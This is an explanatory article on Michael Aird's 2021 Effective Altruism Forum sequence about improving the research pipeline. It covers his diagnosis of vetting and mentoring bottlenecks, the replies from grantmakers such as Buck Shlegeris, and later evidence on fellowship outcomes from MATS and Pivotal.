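# Michael Aird's 2021 sequence on the effective altruism research pipeline

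## What Aird thought was wrong in May 2021

*Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021) is a series of posts by Michael Aird on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. The series covers how newcomers become researchers and how open questions turn into finished research. Aird uses "EA-aligned research" to mean research that people choose for its expected benefit to the world by the movement's standards, whether they do it at a university, an ordinary think tank or an EA organisation.

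In 2021 the movement had a great deal of money for its size. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, very roughly estimated committed funds at about $46 billion, though it said this could easily be off by $10 billion. Some $39 billion belonged to two groups of donors: Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who gave through the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The charity also estimated that there were roughly 7,400 active members and perhaps 650 staff at EA organisations. Donors gave away about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total, and the funds had grown faster than the membership.

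The research organisations were small. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford had 15 full-time researchers, according to its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*. The institute's first focus was longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Rethink Priorities, which does research for funders and charities, had 16 staff at the end of 2020 and spent 72% of its working time on animal welfare.

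Aird was one of those 16. Rethink Priorities (2020) hired him that year as an associate researcher, after longtermist research jobs at two smaller organisations and an earlier background in psychology and teaching. So he wrote as a fairly junior researcher who had recently come through the pipeline himself. (He went on to work in AI policy and grantmaking, and MATS's *Michael Aird* lists him as a board member of that AI safety fellowship.)

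The introduction to *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* appeared on 11 May 2021. It gave no remedies because people who read a draft had advised Aird to let readers think about the problem first. The diagnosis, *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (2021), followed on 14 May, and a post on goals on 21 May. *Intervention options for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021), which ranks nineteen remedies, appeared on 28 May, and the last post, about getting training and credentials outside EA, on 11 September.

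### The puzzle

To Aird, the effective altruism movement seemed to have many people with the skills and desire to do research (or the potential to develop them), a long list of open questions, and funders happy to pay for good answers. These regularly combined to produce new research and new researchers, but slowly, and at any given time plenty of each was left unused. The process also took a lot of what Aird called overhead, meaning one-to-one advice, mentoring, and slow rounds of hiring and grant evaluation. It went wrong when newcomers picked unimportant questions or handled good ones badly, and when organisations and funders passed over strong people and projects.

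Aird thought organisations were short of people they could trust to do good work without much checking or training, and of staff time to check, train and manage everyone else. He was not describing a shortage of applicants.

Aird meant the analysis to cover EA research in general, including animal welfare and global health, though he warned that his framing leaned towards longtermism and research written for EA readers. AI safety is one of several fields in the posts. Despite his criticisms, he thought the existing pipeline was far better than nothing, had been improving, and was probably better than what most comparable communities had. He wrote under the diagnosis that he felt "a little squeamish" about its title, and he offered a blander one.

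### Ten observations

The diagnosis consists of ten numbered observations, which work best as a single argument.

Aird thought that a huge amount of important research clearly remained undone, and pointed to a directory of open research questions that he had compiled earlier. He conceded that many entries were probably unimportant or already answered, but the directory was so large that the substantial fraction left would still be a lot of questions. He thought many organisations and funders would pay for such work if they believed the person would do it well "without requiring too much training or vetting". Vetting here means finding out whether a person or project is good enough to hire or fund. Inexperienced applicants don't meet this condition, and neither do capable ones whose ability is hard to judge. Aird added in a footnote that more money could clearly still achieve more.

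Aird used the label "aspiring/junior researchers" for anyone with little experience who wanted to do some EA research, and he acknowledged that it covers quite different groups. Some want a research career, and some want to find out whether they are suited to one. Others want to learn enough about a topic such as AI to be better civil servants, or have to write a thesis anyway and would like it to be useful. He thought many of them would do more good in another line of work but have no easy way to find this out, so they keep applying and retraining, which burdens them and whoever reads the applications. Many others are well suited to research but never apply, or apply and fail because nobody has the capacity to assess and train them.

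These are opposite errors, and fixing one can easily make the other worse. Encouraging hesitant people to apply brings in some good candidates who had ruled themselves out, but also more people who should have stopped. Aird saw this, and one of the benefits he listed was for unsuited people to spend less time trying. A quicker and more accurate test would reduce both errors.

Aird thought that ten hours of independent work on a blog post might show a person, and perhaps an employer, something about their fit for research. Yet many people never begin, or begin much later than they need to. They may lack time or not know which questions are both important and within their reach. Some doubt that the effort will pay off, or feel that they lack permission. Those who do begin often choose a low-priority question, break it down badly, miss earlier work, or finish without knowing who should read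 the result. One reader, rmoehn, replied with a link to an account of his own attempt at independent AI alignment research and what he could have done better. Aird also noted that a newcomer sometimes does an impressive project and an organisation concludes that the person is probably worth hiring, but lacks the money or managers to hire them.

Aird extended the point to researchers outside the movement, who also have theses and papers to write and could be working on more important questions. David Reinstein, an economist and colleague of Aird's at Rethink Priorities, thought Aird had still underrated this group. Reinstein commented in January 2022 that many academics in economics, philosophy or biology chose research partly to improve the world, and that the movement could do more to win them over.

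Aird's last two observations were about senior people's time. The partial solutions of 2021 (a handful of training programmes, the directory of questions and one-to-one conversations) all used more of it than seemed ideal. But he believed many senior people would gladly give a little, enough for a half-hour call or two, or for a note in a shared database on which questions mattered and whom they would suit. He based this on conversations with both groups and on the number of senior people who had agreed to mentor for existing programmes.

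A shared note about research questions can help hundreds of readers with almost no extra work, but a newcomer who loses motivation or frames a project badly needs somebody to read drafts every week. Aird's evidence that senior people will take a phone call does not show that they have time to do this.

### 665 applicants for about ten places

The one hard number in the introduction comes from Aird's own employer. Rethink Priorities had received about 665 applications for a summer research internship with about ten places, an acceptance rate of 1.5%. (In Rethink Priorities' later account the organisation invited 11 people, nine as visiting fellows and two as interns, which makes it 1.7%.)

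The 1.5% acceptance rate is by itself weak evidence of wasted talent, because people apply to many programmes at once. If the same 665 people had applied to twenty such internships, each would still have accepted 1.5%, but up to 200 applicants, or 30%, could have found a place. It is also unclear from the number of applicants how many of them could do the job.

Benjamin Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, had made this second point in an interview that Aird listed among his influences, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Todd described a recruitment round at Open Philanthropy in which more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the foundation's mission. The foundation gave trials to 12 and hired five, though it had billions of dollars and could have paid for more. Todd inferred that there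 were plenty of strong, willing generalists but not many people who could start doing the research without much training, though he said he was guessing at the foundation's reasons. More broadly, he thought the movement had first lacked money, then talented people, and by 2020 mainly lacked specialist skills and the organisational capacity to find, train and manage the people it had.

Aird wrote in a footnote that Rethink Priorities had turned down many people at the second stage of selection who seemed potentially promising. At the third stage, it rejected some whom it was "fairly confident" it would have been happy to hire with somewhat more funding and management capacity. This is better evidence than the 1.5% because Rethink Priorities had assessed these particular candidates and identified what it lacked. However, Aird didn't say how many there were, and because nobody hired them, the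 organisation's confidence was never tested.

The list includes funding because a 16-person research group could be short of money even in a movement with $46 billion, much as a billionaire might have committed funds that the group had not received. Six months earlier, Rethink Priorities had reported over 350 applications for a research role and "many talented hires" turned away for lack of funds. Such a claim is to be expected in a fundraising appeal, which this was, but the appeal also explained that the group's growth outside animal welfare depended too heavily on one set of grantmakers, EA Funds. One of those funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund, then gave it $248,300 in spring 2021 for research interns and some work on movement strategy. Supervision, the other shortage, remained a constraint. After the summer, managers at Rethink Priorities advised that anyone thinking of hosting an intern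 should first consider how much supervision they could reasonably provide.

### The argument over vetting

For his claim about wary funders, Aird cited *EA is vetting-constrained*, a March 2019 post signed "EA person". Agarwalla (2020), in *Collection of constraints in EA*, names the author as Toon Alfrink and lists rival diagnoses from the same years, which held that the movement lacked networks, appetite for risk or particular skills. Alfrink's puzzle was much like Aird's. The movement had billions of dollars, surplus talented people and, by Alfrink's estimate, 10 to 20 young organisations that would love to use the money to hire them. He suspected both that grantmakers thought some of these organisations fell short and that they were too understaffed to assess others, so played safe. In one of his anecdotes, a project had approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth,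 which kept postponing its answer and at one point admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

Two hours after Aird posted his diagnosis, a commenter called AllAmericanBreakfast objected that the grantmakers who had replied to Alfrink did not support it. Denise Melchin, of a fund for movement-building projects, had received fewer applications than she expected and had time to spare for assessing them. She thought her field lacked mentoring and outreach, and a year later she reported that it still did. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had written that the bottleneck "isn't in vetting precisely". Jan Kulveit of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had said the bottleneck was the time of the few senior experts whom grantmakers must consult. AllAmericanBreakfast concluded that the movement had solved its funding problem and now faced a shortage of excellent projects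 and of people clearly able to carry them out. On this view, there will always be some bottleneck, and having one doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong.

Aird accepted AllAmericanBreakfast's reading of Melchin, but only for her field. He thought Zabel was closer to his own view, and his argument here was the stronger one, because AllAmericanBreakfast had left out the middle of her comment when quoting it. In that passage, Zabel said that the easy grants were gone and that each new one took more effort, whether to find the project, vet it, advise an inexperienced team or refocus the plan. She wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors. Aird called Kulveit's remark mixed. He answered the point that there is always some bottleneck by saying that the problem is the state of the world, and that noticing which resource is short helps people supply it.

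Their disagreement then narrowed to whether grantmakers were already judging projects as well as they could, as AllAmericanBreakfast had assumed. Aird answered that grantmakers often make no real judgement and move on after a quick look suggests that a project is weak, or merely hard to assess. On 5 June he added that several managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund had just described strong vetting constraints in a public question session. He also gave the original comment a weak downvote and apologetically explained why.

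Some evidence from that session also supported the other side. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, said that the EA Infrastructure Fund was "quite constrained by promising applications" and had a lot of money available. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that the fund made 26 grants from 58 applications in its spring round, not counting those it dismissed at once. This 45% approval rate suggests that the fund did not have a large backlog of good proposals, though it leaves out everyone who never applied.

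Much of the disagreement seems to be about how to classify the same problem. Suppose a few hours with an experienced researcher would turn a capable person with a vague plan into a good applicant. AllAmericanBreakfast would say a project was missing, Alfrink an assessor and Zabel a mentor, but the same few hours would meet all three needs. If Kulveit was right, hiring more grantmakers helps less than one would expect, because the new staff must consult the same busy experts. Another of Alfrink's readers disputed this, arguing that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in what they fund and look mainly at the founding team. That may be true for a start-up with a team to assess, but it helps less with a first research project by somebody with no track record.

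### Which stage matters, and what Aird left out

In June Linch Zhang, whom Rethink Priorities had hired in the same year as Aird, asked which part of the pipeline the posts were about and which part they should be about. He pictured a person becoming interested in EA, then becoming a junior, an intermediate and finally a senior researcher. He had read the posts as mostly about the first step. He knew of no principled reason to think that step was the most important, and could think of strong arguments for the later ones. The question was practical for him because he had to divide his time between mentoring others and seeking mentorship.

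Aird replied that he had many intersecting pipelines in mind, including one that draws established academics towards more important questions, and that he did not favour any stage. He had little general advice on dividing one's time, except that mentorship and management were a serious bottleneck and would probably remain one, so testing one's fit for them might matter more than people assume. This does not fully answer the question. Most of the ten observations concern entrants, and if mentors are scarce, each additional entrant worsens the shortage until some entrants become mentors. Aird does not estimate in the posts how long that takes or how many people stay long enough. He was also agnostic on whether the movement gained more from a larger number of good researchers or from a few exceptional ones, which would affect how selective a programme should be.

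Aird acknowledged that the posts rested on limited work and experience. He had spent roughly 50 hours on them, though he had been thinking about the topic since early 2020. He had about 17 months of full-time research experience, six in academia, where he produced one paper, and eleven at EA organisations. He had not looked into metascience, the study of how research itself works. He had also run no surveys or interviews, which he called a weakness, and he advised anyone planning to spend heavily on the problem to run some first. His explanations of why newcomers hold back, or why their projects go astray, are therefore the impressions of a well-placed observer, with no indication of which problems are common. He also regretted writing so little about how research reaches the people who might act on it. A pipeline could produce more papers and researchers, and meet every criterion in these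 posts, without changing anyone's decisions.

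## The nineteen proposals and the dispute over mentors

In one post, Aird listed thirteen goals that someone designing a remedy might have. He had first drawn them up for a training programme, and he sorted them into three groups. One group concerns newcomers' later careers, and includes building skills, making contacts, finding out whether research suits them, getting evidence of ability to show employers, and planning what to do next. Another concerns the pipeline itself, and includes learning which remedies work, giving mentors practice, and securing the money and mentors' time to continue. The third, "other goals", includes the direct value of the research, wider interest in EA ideas, a more diverse movement, enjoyment, and avoiding harm, such as hard-to-undo damage to a newcomer's career.

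These goals can conflict. An adviser could steer a student who is choosing a thesis towards an especially important topic, or towards an excellent supervisor who works on something less important. Aird thought the important topic was usually better for producing useful research and getting people interested in EA, while the excellent supervisor was usually better for building skills.

He didn't say which should win, but a passage he recommended under the post favours the supervisor. In it, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who played a key role in the research centre GovAI, guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the answers it produces, such as trained people, credibility and a larger network. But Dafoe adds that for most people the best way to get these benefits may still be to focus on good research.

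### The ranking

A week later Aird published his nineteen proposals, listed in "very roughly descending order" of how important, tractable and neglected he thought each was for the pipeline alone. In early June he asked the managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund for their opinion. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, who was also helping to run a new research organisation, went through the whole list.

| Rank | Aird's proposal | Shlegeris's reply |
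|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create, expand or improve EA research organisations | In favour |
| 2 | Do the same for research training programmes | In favour, but willing mentors are hard to find |
| 3 | Increase or improve grantmaking | Good, but not much of a bottleneck for research |
| 4 | Expand or imitate Effective Thesis, which coaches students on thesis topics | Not excited, at least for longtermist topics |
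| 5 | Make better use of training outside EA | No view yet |
| 6 | Get people outside EA to research priority topics | Quite hard to do |
| 7 | Build a shared database of research questions | Pessimistic |
| 8 | Use Elicit, an automated research assistant, or a similar tool | Pessimistic, though it might turn out to be amazing |
| 9 | Forecast the impact of projects | Worth some effort |
| 10 | Add mentoring, feedback and collaboration, including among peers | Contact with senior researchers is better than contact among juniors |
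| 11 | Improve the vetting of researchers and share the results | In favour |
| 12 | Offer more career advice and introductions | In favour, but it takes very sociable, knowledgeable people |
| 13 | Make it cheaper to live while testing one's fit | Unsure; it may attract less promising people |
| 14 | Write teaching materials | Unsure; mostly rely on materials from outside EA |
| 15 | Create markets for altruism, such as tradable certificates of impact | Loves the idea, but not for this purpose |
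| 16 | Make better use of online forums | In favour |
| 17 | Increase the number of junior researchers | Exceptional ones are scarce |
| 18 | Increase the money available for research | Almost useless |
| 19 | Publicise success stories | Worth somebody's time |

Aird at first mentioned only in a footnote that the order of the proposals was meaningful. He moved this into the main text after a reader, Ben Snodin, said that nineteen options without much structure were a bit overwhelming. Aird had hesitated to emphasize the order because each proposal could take many forms, which made the ranks hard to interpret. He still thought his order was probably better than one readers would form themselves. The difference between eighth and eleventh place doesn't mean much, but Aird gave reasons for what he put near the top and bottom.

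Aird thought EA research organisations should employ a substantial share of the movement's researchers, though not necessarily most, and do much of the vetting and training of newcomers. They could do more of this if they were larger, better or more numerous. He wanted their leaders to plan for growth and to hire people who might later manage others.

He gave little separate argument for training programmes, mostly pointing to examples. In a footnote, he suggested that programmes and organisations make each other more valuable, because organisations have permanent jobs for graduates and programmes supply candidates who are already trained and assessed. Grantmaking came third because improving it would help both newcomers who need support and anyone trying to carry out another proposal on the list. By grantmaking he meant the capacity to assess and create things to fund, rather than the money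 itself.

Aird placed the proposal to increase the number of junior researchers 17th because he shared Benjamin Todd's view that specific skills and organisational capacity were scarcer. A larger pool would still produce some more good researchers and give employers more choice. But the newcomers would give up other work to join it, and some might turn against EA after repeated rejections. He also worried that trust would become harder to maintain and that careless work would hurt the movement's credibility.

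### Does the low rank of money make sense?

More money for research came 18th, even though Aird said Rethink Priorities had turned away good interns partly for lack of money. The conflict is partly resolved because the 18th proposal covers only money meant mainly to produce useful research fairly directly. Aird distinguished this from money for an internship programme, which is meant mainly to improve the pipeline and which he thought might be more valuable for that reason.

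Interns also cost little. A commenter in the EA Infrastructure Fund's question session put interns' pay at $23 to $25 an hour, or about $12,000 to $13,000 for three months of full-time work. The movement gave away about $420 million a year, so it could afford many more interns if a grantmaker approved the money and somebody had time to supervise them.

The distinction works less well for permanent staff. A new researcher's salary at Rethink Priorities pays for research and also enlarges a research organisation, the kind of work Aird ranked first. He acknowledged that many activities have both aims. The low rank is easiest to defend as a claim about the movement's total wealth. On that reading, another billion dollars in a donor's account would do little, but moving some of the existing money to a well-run group could do a lot. Jonas Vollmer of EA Funds made a similar point in the same session.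 When he said his funds could use more money, he meant that they should get some of the abundant funding already available for EA research.

The need for funding also depends on the field. Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute, whose research includes animal advocacy, wrote that his organisation was "primarily funding constrained". His comment is in *MichaelA's Quick takes* (2019), Aird's thread of short notes. Shlegeris, who thought more money would hardly help longtermist research, agreed that farm animal welfare could probably absorb a good deal. So 18th place seems about right for longtermism in 2021 but too low for animal welfare.

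### The cost of a mentor

Shlegeris thought the main shortage was of people willing to mentor, and that researchers should mentor more, for perhaps an hour or two a week per person. He was very enthusiastic about funding anyone who had a mentor and would be somewhat accountable for doing something useful. Each grant would take him about two hours: half an hour with the applicant, half an hour with the mentor and an hour of overhead. If the grants lasted four months, he could handle 40 people in five hours a week.

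By Aird's figures, 40 grants at two hours each would take a grantmaker 80 hours, or five hours a week for 16 weeks. Mentoring the same 40 people for one to two hours a week over those 16 weeks would take 640 to 1,280 hours, eight to sixteen times as much, and would occupy one or two people full time.

The calculation leaves out the time spent on rejected applications. If he approved 45% of all applications, as the fund did that spring, and spent two hours on each, he would need to assess about 89 to make 40 grants. That would take roughly 180 hours, still far less than the mentoring.

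A more serious limitation is that two hours is enough only because a mentor has already done some of the vetting by looking at the applicant and agreeing to help. Many of Aird's newcomers had no mentor, so a grantmaker would find them much harder to judge. Aird and Shlegeris disagreed less about grantmaking than they appear to in the table, since Aird also wanted grantmakers to support new organisations and programmes, and Shlegeris agreed that grantmaking capacity was more of a bottleneck outside research itself.

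They disagreed more about money. Aird was surprised by the strength of Shlegeris's answer and asked how it fitted with the fund's own requests for donations. Shlegeris replied that when he turned down a grant, he was usually less worried about the cost than about doing damage, including to the movement's culture. He guessed that a new donor with $100 billion would increase the total value of longtermist work by perhaps 20%.

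### Exceptional newcomers

Shlegeris also thought Todd was wrong about junior researchers. In his view, the number of "extremely promising" ones was a bottleneck, and there was plenty of mentoring available for them. He had twice met undergraduates at EA conferences whom he immediately wanted to hire, and he would happily have spent ten hours a week managing three more people like them.

This is compatible with a shortage of mentors, because he thought mentoring was more of a constraint for a different group, such as people in the top quarter of Stanford undergraduates for research ability. He advised good but less exceptional students to learn a specific skill first, such as programming, machine learning or reviewing the biology literature. They could do this without much help from senior researchers, who would then have more reason to take them on.

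Two undergraduates are thin evidence that a busy researcher will find time for a brilliant student but not for a merely good one, though the claim seems plausible. Both had impressed Shlegeris in person, so the evidence leaves out equally able people who are shy or can't get to a conference. If exceptional people are hard to recognise in advance, finding more of them means looking at more people, which makes a larger pool and better vetting more valuable than they first appear.

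Shlegeris wondered about designing an interview for this purpose. He had helped design the interview Triplebyte used to assess programmers for employers, and Aird's list included a similar service for EA researchers. Aird thought the service could solve most of the vetting problem if it ran efficiently and employers trusted it. Max Daniel, another manager of the fund, liked the idea but worried that different interviewers would rate the same person differently. The real shortage might be of people who are good at judging others, which a better interview wouldn't fix.

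### Why a mentor should need the work

Shlegeris wanted mentors to choose projects they found interesting and to aim for results they considered useful, because he thought they would otherwise be tempted not to try very hard. A senior researcher's assistant had told Aird much the same thing from the assistant's perspective, and Aird posted notes of their call on 16 May 2021.

The assistant mostly reviewed literature that the senior researcher needed and used, so the researcher had a strong reason to explain quickly what was wrong or missing. The assistant thought that if he had worked on separate projects, the researcher would have been more like a teacher grading an essay. He believed he had learned more than he would have in a PhD. But he got little practice in choosing a question or starting from a blank page, and had no public work with his name on it.

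Aird changed his mind partly because of this call. He had assumed that newcomers would learn more, and show more of their ability, by running their own projects than by doing pieces of somebody else's, which he saw mainly as a way to get useful research done. He now thought that which was better depended on the details. If the assistant was right, an hour of mentoring is also less of a sacrifice than it seems, because the mentor gets something back.

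Aird had heard from only two such assistants. Both were very positive, but both worked for researchers who were presumably good to work for. The commenter HStencil, an assistant in or near economics at a large university, warned that bad supervisors are common in academia and hard to spot before taking the job. HStencil added that a bad assistant can take up more of a supervisor's time than they save. Harris doubted that his own organisation would have enough work for a full-time assistant, and asked why it wouldn't just hire a full researcher.

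Readers also suggested ways to need less of senior researchers' time. Harris proposed paying people to write literature reviews, since in his experience this work required colleagues' help mostly at the start and end. Aird recorded an idea for less selective programmes in schools, universities and local groups. A new PhD student might not be ready to supervise a research fellow but could supervise a school pupil, and would learn to mentor by doing so.

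### Senior recruits and training outside EA

On 11 June Linch Zhang pointed out that Aird's list had left out another source of senior people, established researchers who become interested in EA. Zhang thought the movement could try to recruit more of them. They might be able to supervise others soon after arriving, while beginners need supervision first. Zhang had no very obvious examples, but suggested the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others.

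Aird agreed that he hadn't emphasised this enough and offered Dafoe as another example. A commenter, HowieL, disagreed, quoting an interview in which Dafoe said he had been interested in AI since his student days. Dafoe had contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom after DeepMind's program AlphaGo showed in 2016 how good machines had become at Go. Zhang asked whether Dafoe would have done the same if there had been much less public writing of Bostrom's quality. Aird thought that even bringing the move forward by five years would be useful.

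The September post, *Improving EAs' use of non-EA options for research training, credentials, testing fit* (2021), discusses how newcomers can also learn from senior people who never join the movement. Aird had little first-hand knowledge of PhDs, think tanks or government jobs, and relied on conversations and some light research. He thought many non-EA institutions had more experience and money than EA organisations. There are also far more non-EA institutions, so the best supervisors in a field are rarely EAs. Credentials from these institutions carry more weight with most employers, and training there takes up less of senior EA researchers' time.

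The drawbacks of a PhD are mostly about fit. A student may not find a supervisor for an important but unfashionable question, or may get little practice in habits that Aird valued, such as thinking in probabilities. A PhD often commits a person to a narrow subject for years, and an unfinished one is a poor credential, so starting one is a slow and risky way to find out whether one likes research. Some EA employers would learn more about a candidate from a good piece of research on a blog. People might also drift away from the values they started with.

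Aird suggested that somebody compile a list of PhD supervisors who either worked on important topics or would let students do so. He thought this would take only a few days. Some students would then not have to choose between a good topic and a good supervisor. He also suggested paying for EAs to work at prestigious think tanks. He believed these think tanks had more freedom than universities because their reports didn't need to pass peer review, and that some would let a funder choose both the person and the topic.

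The next day a commenter, Locke_USA, corrected this account. Think tanks do face less peer review, but their work has to look relevant to policy, and few would want speculative research about the distant future. Locke_USA guessed that more than 75% of EA researchers would struggle with these constraints. Reputable think tanks also worry about looking bought, so many would refuse somebody whose funder had told them what to write. The easiest solution is to join a think tank that already works on the topic, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative for nuclear weapons. Locke_USA still strongly supported funding people at think tanks, at least in the United States, where think tanks matter more than elsewhere.

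### The database Aird gave up on

In the introduction to the series, Aird promised to describe one proposal, the database of research questions, in detail, hoping that somebody would either build it or give a good argument against it. The idea grew out of *A central directory for open research questions* (2020), his earlier collection of other people's lists. There he had imagined breaking each question into smaller ones and adding useful reading, the skills required and perhaps a cash prize.

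Shlegeris objected that the database would mostly help people who had very little supervision, and that finding them mentors would be better. Aird largely agreed, but replied that the database was partly meant to help people find mentors.

There was already some evidence that lists of questions don't get much use. When the directory came out, Edo Arad, who worked with EA groups in Israel, reported that nobody had contacted him about taking on a project from his own similar list. He thought people found it hard to work alone on somebody else's problem. In *Negative thoughts on a proposal for a database of project ideas*, posted on 3 June 2021, NegativeNuno (2021) gave an unnamed person's plan for a central database a 70% chance of failure, a number he said he had made up in under 15 minutes. He had more informative experience from recruiting about ten volunteers and then collecting small projects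 for them. All of them dropped out, including one who had planned to write her master's thesis on her project. He advised getting a firm commitment from an existing group first, then building a small list for it.

Aird drafted the promised post, but in a December 2021 comment on the directory he said he no longer planned to publish it or to strongly encourage others to work on the idea. He offered to explain why if asked. In the same comment he said he knew of nobody who had definitely picked a project from the directory and finished it, which he found "kinda surprising and sad". (A reader, Peter Slattery, replied a month later that he did return to the directory when thinking about what to research next.) By then Aird was concentrating on training programmes with good mentors, helping research organisations grow, and sharing advice about research and management.

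## What fellowships since 2021 show about training and selection

Aird ranked research training programmes second among his proposals, although in 2021 he had only a few new programmes to judge by. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, both ran summer research fellowships. Most of the evidence since then comes from MATS, which is now a nonprofit with Aird on its board. Ryan Kidd, who became its co-director in 2022, first ran it as SERI MATS.

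MATS trains people to do research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), security and governance. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows join a "stream", a group of fellows and mentors with a shared research agenda. Many mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Applicants rank the streams, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer. Most fellows then do an independent project, which MATS says they usually plan with their mentor in the first few weeks.

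Letting a fellow choose a question within a mentor's agenda is a compromise between running one's own project and assisting a senior researcher. The mentor has some use for the results because they fit the agenda. The fellow still gets practice in choosing a question and ends up with work to show employers.

The main programme usually lasts about twelve weeks, but 75 of the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 cohort went on to a six-month extension, according to MATS. People on an earlier extension told MATS that by the end of the main programme they had only just built up momentum and were far from publishable results.

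So training a researcher this way takes most of a year or more and is expensive. In the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month for twelve weeks, then $7,680 a month for another six to twelve months if they win a place on the extension. Excluding housing, meals and computing, the stipends for both stages total roughly $65,000 to $111,000, about five to nine times the pay of a three-month EA intern in 2021.

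### What became of the alumni

MATS published its latest figures in a call for applicants that closed on 6 September 2026. It reported having 631 alumni and said that 75% of those who had graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. It also reported that 10% had co-founded an AI safety start-up that was still active.

| Call closed | Alumni | Share working in AI safety or security | Citations of their publications |
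|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, October 2025 | over 450 | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 | over 5,200 |
| MATS, January 2026 | 446 | about 80% | over 7,400 |
| MATS, June 2026 | 527 | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 | over 12,300 |
| MATS, September 2026 | 631 | 75% of those who graduated before 2026 | over 17,000 |

The drop from 80% to 75% may hide a larger drop among recent graduates, because the later figure covers the earlier graduates plus those of 2025. If the 2025 graduates make up a third of the larger group, and 80% of the earlier graduates still work in the field, then only about 65% of the 2025 graduates do. They have had less time to find a job, and jobs may also have become harder to find.

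The calls don't explain how MATS arrived at these percentages. An older MATS study, published in October 2024, explains its method much more fully. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or the closely related field of AI control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong.

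If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 56 of them reported alignment work. The true share was between 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 who didn't answer did such work, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are probably more likely to answer a survey from the programme that helped them. If half of those who didn't answer worked in the field, the share would be 63%. If only jobs and internships count, the range is 22% to 76%.

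How the independent researchers supported themselves also matters, since "independent" can mean having a generous grant or being between jobs. A smaller follow-up gives some idea. About five months after an extension that ran from April to July 2024, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 participants. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, but six of the 18 were independent researchers and three had no work. Most participants had hoped to join a leading AI company's safety team, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do this and succeeded.

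These results are sobering because everyone on the extension had secured funding and a mentor's endorsement. Mentors had also been optimistic about the cohort these fellows came from, telling MATS that 41% of those they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year. Of the 18 who replied, about three had found work at established organisations. This isn't a fair test of the forecast, since the year was not quite up and "could" is weaker than "will". Prospects seem to have improved since then. By autumn 2025 MATS counted more than 200 alumni at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

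Aird may not have wanted a high percentage of participants to end up in the field, since he hoped that some newcomers would discover that research doesn't suit them. One respondent to the 2024 survey came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community, but called this "maybe a realization for the better". If that person has since found more suitable work outside the field, the programme achieved one of Aird's goals, even though the percentage fell.

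### Would they have got there anyway?

None of these percentages measures the effect of a fellowship. MATS picks able people who already care about AI safety, and many of them would have entered the field without it. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. People with that much commitment would presumably have kept trying to enter the field if MATS had rejected them.

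MATS did ask alumni what would have happened without the programme. Of those asked about a publication, 78% said that it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and it is hard for alumni to judge what they would have done otherwise. Fewer reported a definite gain in time, with 10% saying that MATS had sped up the publication by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. When MATS asked how it had helped them get through job interviews, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could recognise. This suggests that fellows believe they gain skills as well as a credential.

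The founders' accounts are more convincing because each concerns a single event whose causes the founder knows well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, told MATS that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the programme. Timaeus, another research group started by alumni, was more cautious, saying that its research agenda would probably have appeared in some form anyway but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. A few organisations like these could be worth more than all the other fellows' careers combined, yet they would barely affect a placement rate.

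Kidd says MATS emphasizes accelerating people more than converting them to AI safety. He thinks producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that most fellows would have entered the field eventually. But then MATS should measure how much sooner they enter it. The share of alumni in the field at some later date doesn't show this, because two groups could both reach 75% even if one got there two years earlier.

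Aird proposed comparing participants with similar people who did not take part. Applicants who just missed a place on a fellowship are a natural comparison group, but none of the well-known AI safety programmes seems to have published such a study. Without disrupting anything, a programme could compare the 100 weakest applicants it accepted over several rounds with the 100 strongest it rejected, by looking up what they were all doing 18 months later. Many people's jobs and papers are public, so the study would depend much less on who answers surveys.

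If 75% of the accepted group and 60% of the rejected group were working in AI safety, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. A comparison of this size could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one, unless several programmes pooled their data. The comparison would be less reliable at MATS, because mentors choose their own fellows and no single score decides who gets in. Some rejected applicants would also have gone to another fellowship, so the study would partly compare MATS with other fellowships.

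A more basic objection is that a study of applicants near the cut-off will miss most of a programme's value if that value comes from two or three outstanding fellows. However, outstanding people are the most likely to succeed without help, so their later success is poor evidence that the programme helped them.

Other fellowships have published less. Pivotal, which also trains AI safety researchers, reports 129 alumni from seven cohorts and lists some of their employers, but gives no percentage. Its fellows rate it 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but Pivotal warns applicants that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

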